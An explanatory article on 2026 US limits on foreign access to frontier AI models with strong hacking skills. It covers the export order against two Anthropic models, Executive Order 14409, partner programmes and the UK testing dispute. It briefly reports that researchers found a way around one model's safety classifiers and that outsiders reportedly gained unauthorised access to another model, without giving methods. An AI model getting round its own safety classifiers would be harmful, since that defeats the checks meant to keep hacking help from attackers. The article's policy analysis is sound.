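# Temporary government limits on foreign access to frontier AI models

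## Frontier models, critical infrastructure and what counts as foreign access

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable overall as the best models available at the time. In 2026 the United States government began to limit who abroad could use the most capable ones, arguing that American networks and critical infrastructure should be secured first. The newest models had become so good at breaking into computers that anyone with early access could use them to attack, or to fix weaknesses before others attacked. That year's measures included a June export order against two models from the American company Anthropic, and Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary program to give federal agencies early access to new models.

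Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a country's security, economy or public health, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of its operators, so the term covers small local operators as well as the national grid and big banks. Foreign access means use of a model by people or organisations outside the controlling country, or by foreign nationals inside it. The idea of counting foreign nationals inside the country comes from export law, and it had large practical effects in June 2026.

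### Holding a model and using one

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or alter it.

Most frontier developers sell the use of their models without giving customers the weights. A customer sends a request over the internet to a data centre that holds the weights, and receives only the answer. Some developers also let cloud companies host their models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud service was offering an Anthropic model to approved customers only.

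Because every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, the developer can filter requests, close an account or switch the model off. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers on 12 June 2026, after receiving the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers had nothing to return because they had never held copies of the models. Anthropic switched the public model back on 1 July.

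When access ends, customers keep the answers a model has already given them, such as code it has written or a list of flaws it has found. Rivals also keep what they have learned by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic reports that it has caught large-scale attempts at this.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. A government can forbid publication beforehand, but no one can recall the copies afterwards, and anyone who holds one can remove its safeguards by training it further. Controls on hosted models are therefore useful roughly until open-weight models catch up. In November 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a limit on a hosted model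 keeps its abilities scarce for months rather than years.

### Why one flaw reaches many countries

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is the update that removes it. Someone has to find the flaw, check that it is real and report it privately to the software's maintainer, who writes and publishes the patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch, and many are slow to do so. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May.

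The delay matters because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that can turn known flaws that many users have not yet patched into working attacks. An operator that takes months to update is therefore exposed even when a fix exists.

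Most of the software involved is used in many countries. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, runs most of the world's servers. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free encryption library in which an Anthropic model found a flaw that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. A water company in Ohio and a hospital in Lisbon may both depend on the same library without knowing it, and a single flaw in that library exposes both to attack. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warns of frozen payment networks, hospital closures, and telephone and internet outages.

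A policy of securing home infrastructure first can also protect foreign users, because when an American company repairs a widely used program, they get the repair once they update. But the policy can also depend on foreigners. An American power station may run code that a foreign company or a volunteer abroad maintains, and that maintainer is best placed to fix a flaw in it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

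The issue became urgent with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model was not trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone.

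An attacker needs two different skills, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is the code that takes advantage of it. In the clearest published comparison of exploit writing, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview try to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

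The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, got results that point the same way as the developer's own numbers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The institute later reported that a newer version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended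 system, though many small utilities and hospitals are presumably not well defended.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier disputed the claims in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the launch "a fantastic PR move" and rejecting the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. He may well be right about finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, notes that the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and older models with that much funding might have found many of the same flaws.

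The evidence on exploits counts against the sceptics. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. It also traced some of the disagreement to published comparisons that used an early version of the model, which was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that customers received. Writing exploits seems more important than finding flaws when deciding who should have access, since a known flaw is no use to an attacker until someone can exploit it. The skill also helps defenders, because a model that can demonstrate an attack raises fewer false alarms for people to check.

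Anthropic gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. The programme began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own code and the open-source code they rely on, and fix what they found. Anthropic reported that the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within about a month.

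Repair went far more slowly. Anthropic had itself searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. The 90-day period had only begun and some repairs were probably not counted, but Anthropic described maintainers as overloaded, and a few had asked it to send reports more slowly. Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious, though a shortage of people to write and check them would be enough to explain it.

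On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) sets the test for joining as whether a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic, and adds that for most partners such an attack might affect more than 100 million people. The company chose partners by how many people depend on their software and did not require them to be American. In October 2026 it moved the partners into a wider programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

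### Three models with confusing names

Accounts of these events tend to conflate three Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. The Brennan Center's analysis, for example, dates Mythos 5 to April, when only Mythos Preview existed.

| Model | Launch | Safeguards against hacking requests | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic relied on restricting access | Glasswing partners |
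| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Few | Glasswing partners |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Strong | The public, worldwide |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. They differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation. When a Fable 5 user asks for something that looks like hacking or touches on certain other risky subjects, the classifiers pass the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 omits the safeguards on hacking so that defenders can do their work. Anthropic described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

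The June order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Anthropic's other models. It cut off at most a few hundred organisations from Mythos 5, but it cut off the general public from Fable 5, which had safeguards so that the public could use it. Whether an argument for restricting one model also applies to the other depends on how well the classifiers hold up.

### Exports that never leave the country

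An export control is a legal rule requiring a government licence before a listed item or technology may go to foreign places or people. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples and interprets the executive order as treating advanced AI similarly.

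The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main US export control system. Its regulations define an export more broadly than people usually do. Under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", including electronically, is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the law treats the release as if it had gone to the person's own country. Technology means, roughly, the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. Source code is a program in the form that people write. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form that machines run.

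According to the University of Oregon's *Export Controls Definitions*, letting someone inspect a technology, discussing it with them, or letting them work with it under expert guidance is enough to count as release. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example that sharing infrared camera technology with a Chinese national in the United States may count as exporting it to China, even though nothing has crossed a border.

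The deemed export rule exempts US citizens, green card holders, and protected persons such as refugees and people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It covers tourists, students, visiting researchers, diplomats and employees on temporary visas. If someone has ties to several foreign countries, their most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally determines which country counts, as the bureau's *Deemed exports* explains. A parallel rule on deemed re-exports applies abroad, for instance when a firm in one country shares controlled American technology with an employee from another.

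These rules suit a laboratory or a factory, where an employer knows its staff and can check their papers, but they work badly for a public internet service. The June order barred "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company can usually estimate a customer's location fairly well, but a green-card holder and a student on a visa may share an office in Boston and a company account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so a rule about foreigners shut out Americans as well. Lawyers dispute whether letting someone question a hosted model exports anything at all.

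### Four kinds of limit, by whom they exclude

An **adversary limit** excludes hostile states and the people who work for them. American export law already has similar rules. Its definition of an export covers the transfer of most spacecraft to a foreign owner only when the recipient is in, or a national of, a country under a US arms embargo.

A **limit by nationality** excludes all foreigners, allies included. The order of 12 June was one.

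A **partner list** excludes everyone whom the developer or the government has not chosen. Glasswing, which began as a company's list, had partners in more than 15 countries. On 26 June the government approved its own list, which covered only organisations in the United States. The approval let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) put the number at over 100 companies and institutions. A partner list can therefore have the same effect as a limit by nationality without mentioning nationality.

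A **pause** temporarily excludes everyone. Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, the federal government may have a model for up to 30 days before even trusted partners receive it. The June order became a pause in practice because Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from others.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Under this request, the institute would remain a testing partner but would have to wait for the American review.

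The four limits also differ in what a developer has to know about its users. A pause requires no knowledge of them. A partner list requires one careful check per organisation, which is probably why both Anthropic and the government resorted to lists. A limit by nationality requires a passport check on every user. An adversary limit would exclude the fewest innocent people, but it is the hardest to enforce because the developer has to identify the real users behind false names and front companies.

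These limits also differ in how they help defenders. A temporary limit is usually meant to give defenders at home a head start, a period when they can use a model and others cannot. A limit by nationality gives that head start to every defender at home, if the developer can tell users' nationalities, and a partner list gives it to those on the list. A pause does not directly help a hospital or a water company, which has to wait like everyone else, unless the agencies that hold the model use the time to find flaws and get them patched.

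## What the United States did in 2026

In 2026 the American government limited access to frontier models through an executive order, a letter to one company and a series of requests to developers. Only the text of the executive order has been published. The evidence for the rest comes from company announcements and from what officials, mostly unnamed, told reporters.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary scheme for the models that do best on it.

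The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the process is classified, the agencies tell developers only as much about the assessments as they think appropriate. Neither foreign nor American customers can know in advance whether the next model will qualify.

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". A draft in May had allowed 90 days. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. In return, the agencies must keep the model confidential and guard against leaks by their staff.

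The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, not to its public release. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October could give it to the government from 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so everyone else could wait for months without anyone breaching its terms.

The order does not exclude foreigners, so a German power company or a Japanese bank could in principle be a trusted partner. The joint choice of partners can still favor Americans. Its purposes include strengthening "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", and the order does not specify whose infrastructure, although its opening section commits the administration to "an America First cybersecurity effort". A separate provision directs agencies to help state and local authorities and small infrastructure operators get covered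 models "where appropriate".

Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order added the classified threshold, a leading role for the NSA and a government say in who else gets a model early.

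The Congressional Research Service also saw weaknesses in the design. A voluntary scheme misses any large developer that declines to join, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models in federal systems also gives attackers a reason to break into those systems.

Under its final clause, section 3 of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the clause does not affect other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have. The Commerce Department already had the power to license exports and used it ten days later.

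### The order of 12 June

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national's access to them. Officials acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities without giving details of the concern, and officials described their evidence only verbally. American officials and UK AISI had already worked with Anthropic to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

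The government has not published the letter, so outsiders must infer its legal form. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, treats the letter as an export control and says it escalates the use of such controls against foreign access to AI. Digital Applied (2026), an online industry guide and a much weaker source, identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. That is probably right, since press reports on the lifting of the restrictions also describe a licence requirement.

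Such a letter is fast because the department doesn't have to draft and publish a general rule. It tells the company that a particular export now needs a licence, and exporting without one is illegal from then on. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences. But according to Digital Applied, the requirement was for individual licences, which amounts to a ban for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

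Much of the harm came from the order taking effect immediately, which forced Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it might have built a nationality check or set up a separate service for American companies that could vouch for their staff. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

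The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so foreign members of Project Glasswing presumably kept access to Mythos Preview, which according to Anthropic was not much weaker than Mythos 5.

The known reasons for the June order concern foreign misuse rather than securing American infrastructure first. The South China Morning Post, carrying a Reuters report, attributed the administration's approach to fear of misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. That fear would justify excluding some foreigners, and perhaps all of them if no one can tell them apart, but it does not depend on how quickly American companies patch their software. Two weeks later, the government's choice of whom to let back in showed that it was putting American infrastructure first.

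### Reopening Mythos 5 and lifting the controls

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that, in the company's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Reuters saw the Commerce Department's letter, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), and Anthropic confirmed the decision the same day.

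The size and make-up of the group are less certain. The figure of more than 100 companies and institutions, including many Fortune 500 companies, came from one unnamed person who knew about the directive. Fatimah noted that it was unclear which companies would get access. Such a group seems quite different from the rural hospitals and community banks in the executive order, although they may well run software that the large companies make.

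Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable for another five days, even to Americans. A list of approved organisations was easy to draw up for Mythos 5 but made no sense for a mass-market product like Fable 5.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Reuters first reported the news, citing an unnamed person, and Anthropic confirmed it on the record within hours, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

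The Next Web reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The public knows the commitments from Anthropic, which presented them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- **Testing before release.** For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, chosen government partners get earlier access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff work alongside the government's testers.
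- **Sharing information.** Anthropic tells the government promptly about significant ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse. It also shares its reports on attackers before publishing them, and takes part in the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic sets up teams to work on shared government priorities and gives the government a large allocation of computing power for testing and research.
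- **A common standard.** Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The commitment on testing closely resembles the scheme in the executive order. Anthropic had already been working with the government on that approach for about ten weeks and may have intended to join anyway. Still, a company whose best product has just been shut down can't easily decline a voluntary scheme, and other developers were watching. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider how the suspension would affect industry compliance. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile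 truce.

Lifting the order changed little at first for foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5. They were no longer legally barred, but when Anthropic announced the lifting, it had restored the model only to the American organisations approved on 26 June. It said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, "domestic and international". Foreign access therefore remained limited after the order ended, now under an understanding between the company and the government.

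### GPT-5.6 and the question of who approves

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that there were about 20 partners and that Washington had approved them under the executive order. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

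OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly went further in private, telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) attributes this to a report by The Information. The account is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's public admission that it had given the government its partners' details.

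No one has produced a legal order requiring the delay. The executive order probably could not have required it, because its scheme was voluntary and the agencies still had five weeks left to write it on 26 June. OpenAI was therefore following a procedure that did not yet officially exist, two weeks after the government had used its power against a competitor.

The delay excluded most Americans as well as foreigners. In effect, about 20 partner organisations had access while everyone else waited.

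In mid-July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, as republished by ChinaTechNews). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its similar programme for cyber defenders. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. An unnamed White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approval for private companies' AI releases.

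Both accounts could be true. The government can have a say in who receives a restricted model without approving or rejecting releases, and the executive order provides for this. The known cases partly support CNBC's sources. The government approved the American recipients of Mythos 5, and OpenAI gave the government details of its GPT-5.6 partners. It is still unproven that officials had taken over the choice of recipients for every future model, or that a developer who disagreed with them would have had to give way.

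### The framework of August

The deadline for the threshold and the voluntary scheme was 1 August. The government has not published the August framework. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because publishing them could show attackers which abilities most worry the NSA, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. Without a published text, a foreign company cannot find out whether it can become a trusted partner, who would decide, or when a limit on a particular model ends.

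Outsiders also can't easily tell which delays the government causes. In early August OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days later it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the older model that refuses fewer security requests. Because OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to its test results, present evidence doesn't support counting the delay as a government measure.

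Anthropic meanwhile let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them the model. From 21 August, its business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they own through a product called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic announced no nationality condition for this service.

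Seven weeks after the export controls had ended, Anthropic was still working out with the government who could use the model directly. The company said that it was widening Project Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", with a focus on those who protect critically important infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

### The request concerning UK AISI

Anthropic released the next versions on 1 September. Fable 5.1 went to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

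UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked the institute to wait for an American review. Stan, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

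An unnamed senior administration official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported this, from Reuters. Of the year's measures on foreign access, this is the one for which an official most plainly argued for securing home infrastructure first. It applied to a close ally's government tester, which had been looking for weaknesses in American models on a voluntary basis for years.

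The same official said that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but it seems more likely that the policy was new or that officials had begun to enforce it more strictly. In June, Anthropic reported that UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. American agencies may have seen that model first, but if the institute had always had to wait for them, its exclusion in September would not have been the first.

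It is also unclear when the government made its request. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the request became public. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict access. If so, the government had told Anthropic what it wanted by the start of September. Butcher uses the word "ordered", while other accounts describe a request. No one has identified a law that would have required the companies to agree.

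The request did not keep every new American model from UK AISI, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 29 September (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). OpenAI may have supplied the model before the request, or after an American review.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute models before release. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Butcher, summarizing the Telegraph report, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind's models, although the September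 reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The position in early December

The request concerning UK AISI has probably ended. This conclusion is based on the Telegraph's report, because the administration has not announced the reversal or published the original request. No later report suggests that officials have renewed the request.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to all users, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model's product page, lists no requirement that applicants be American. It also invites security teams to apply for Mythos 5.1, which suggests that the September limit to American organisations has also ended.

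Foreigners may still not have access to Mythos 5.2, despite the lack of a written condition. Anthropic has not published a list of foreign organisations with access, and it may still consult the government about applicants. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that, from 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector could also use the model through Amazon's cloud service for government work.

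On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and confirms exploitable flaws, and offered it to defenders through Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The foreign organisations that have received it are also not publicly known. UK AISI is the only foreign body known to have had early or special access to a GPT-6 model, though it is unclear when it received Astra.

By early December, the government had no acknowledged measure in force that barred foreigners as a class from an American frontier model. Foreign access to the models most capable of hacking depended on the developers' vetting and whatever influence officials kept over it.

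### The measures compared

| Measure | Legal form | Whom it excluded | Stated end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access under Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Executive order; voluntary for developers | Everyone outside the federal government at first, then everyone except trusted partners | Up to 30 days for the government's stage; none for the partners' stage | Still in force |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Unpublished export control letter to Anthropic, probably an "is informed" letter | All foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | None made public | Lifted on 30 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July |
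| Partial reopening of Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department letter, seen by Reuters | Everyone except a group of US organisations, reportedly more than 100 | None made public | Export controls ended on 30 June; foreign partners were still waiting then |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Government request, confirmed by OpenAI | Everyone except about 20 partners | No date; wider release to follow | July |
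| August framework | Voluntary scheme under the executive order; unpublished | Not public | Not public | No end announced |
| Mythos 5.1 for US organisations, 1 September | Anthropic's decision, in coordination with the government | All foreign organisations, including UK AISI | "As quickly as possible" | Unclear; open to applications by late November |
| Request concerning UK AISI, reported 24 September | Informal request from ONCD, according to unnamed officials | UK AISI, before release | When the US review of each model was complete | Reversed by 11 October, according to the Telegraph |

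## The case for protecting home infrastructure first

The Trump administration has not published a full defence of the 2026 limits. Officials gave their reasons in a letter to Anthropic, a congressional hearing, speeches and anonymous remarks to reporters, and analysts at several think tanks have defended parts of the policy. Officials and analysts both argue that American defenders should get each new model first and use it to fix the most dangerous flaws, and that others can have it afterwards.

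According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, which criticizes the policy, the White House saw a "window of opportunity" for American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries acquired similar tools.

### What officials have said

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the June order was meant to keep the models from hostile military intelligence services, the danger Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named in his letter to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

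On the day of the order, an administration official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access* (2026). That estimate fits Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies until 2 July to step up the defence of military, national security and civilian federal systems.

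These two reasons imply different times to end a limit. One that gives defenders time for repairs can end once the repairs are made, while one that keeps a model from foreign spies should last until the model is safe to release or the spies have something as good. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models when he lifted the controls, so he was still reasoning about spies.

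By September officials were talking more about buying time. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and head of ONCD, told a conference that the United States and allied governments were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". CyberScoop's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* reported the speech two weeks before the request concerning UK AISI became public.

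### The argument in steps

**New models find flaws faster than people can fix them.** Cairncross thinks AI has "dragged to the surface problems that have been latent in this space for decades" rather than created new ones, after years in which organisations neglected basic security. Many old flaws therefore remain, and each more capable model suddenly exposes more of them to whoever is using it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a think tank report, warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws before users can install the patches.

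**Defenders can fix the flaws a model finds and attackers can exploit them, so it matters who gets the model first.** Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities after it received Mythos Preview, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. If attackers had received the model on the same day, they could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still writing patches. Cairncross says the race is exponential: "Once you fall behind, it is much more difficult to make it up".

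The head start only helps while adversaries lack an equivalent model. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, the Financial Times opinion article *China's own Mythos is coming* estimated that China's best models were about seven months behind the American ones and concluded that the United States had that long to secure its entire digital infrastructure.

Another think tank report, IAPS's *After Mythos*, argues that restricting a model helps defenders only if agencies share what they learn. To address this, the administration launched Gold Eagle in July. This clearinghouse, which the executive order called for, collects reports of flaws, checks them and decides which to fix first. At the launch, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain", according to the White House (2026).

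**Each added user raises the chance of theft or misuse.** In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 120. A small group from a private online forum had reportedly got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*).

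The chance of a leak rises with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access in any given month. The chance of at least one leak that month is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 45% with 120.

The White House also objected in April because it worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, including the NSA. When computing power is scarce, adding a foreign user can leave less of it for defenders at home, even if that user is perfectly trustworthy.

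The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) makes the fullest published case for keeping early access narrow. The think tank would exclude most of the federal government at first. It would start with vetted teams in agencies such as the NSA, US Cyber Command and the FBI, and in some cases add private operators whose failure would have national consequences. It worries about the security of the model's findings as well as the model itself, because a stolen collection of vulnerability reports and working exploits would show an adversary where to attack.

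**A government is responsible first for its own country's infrastructure.** If hackers shut down hospitals in Ohio, Americans will blame their own officials. Nick Andersen, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, told the audience at the September conference that without serious changes soon, they would have to explain to their families "why we didn't do enough". The Foundation for American Innovation argues that American AI "should defend America first", and that a lead in building models will not protect the country unless defenders can use them.

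**A limit that ends once the fixes are made costs American companies less than a permanent one.** Supporters of the policy generally want these companies to keep selling their models abroad. The official who defended the June order also told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". A short limit delays foreign sales, but under a permanent one American companies would lose those customers to foreign competitors.

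A short limit may work unusually well for software. Another Lawfare article suggested that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' lead with Mythos, whereas vaccines and stockpiles against biological threats take far longer to prepare. But each new model is likely to expose new flaws, so supporters of a temporary limit are in effect proposing a series of them.

### Why the limit follows nationality and place

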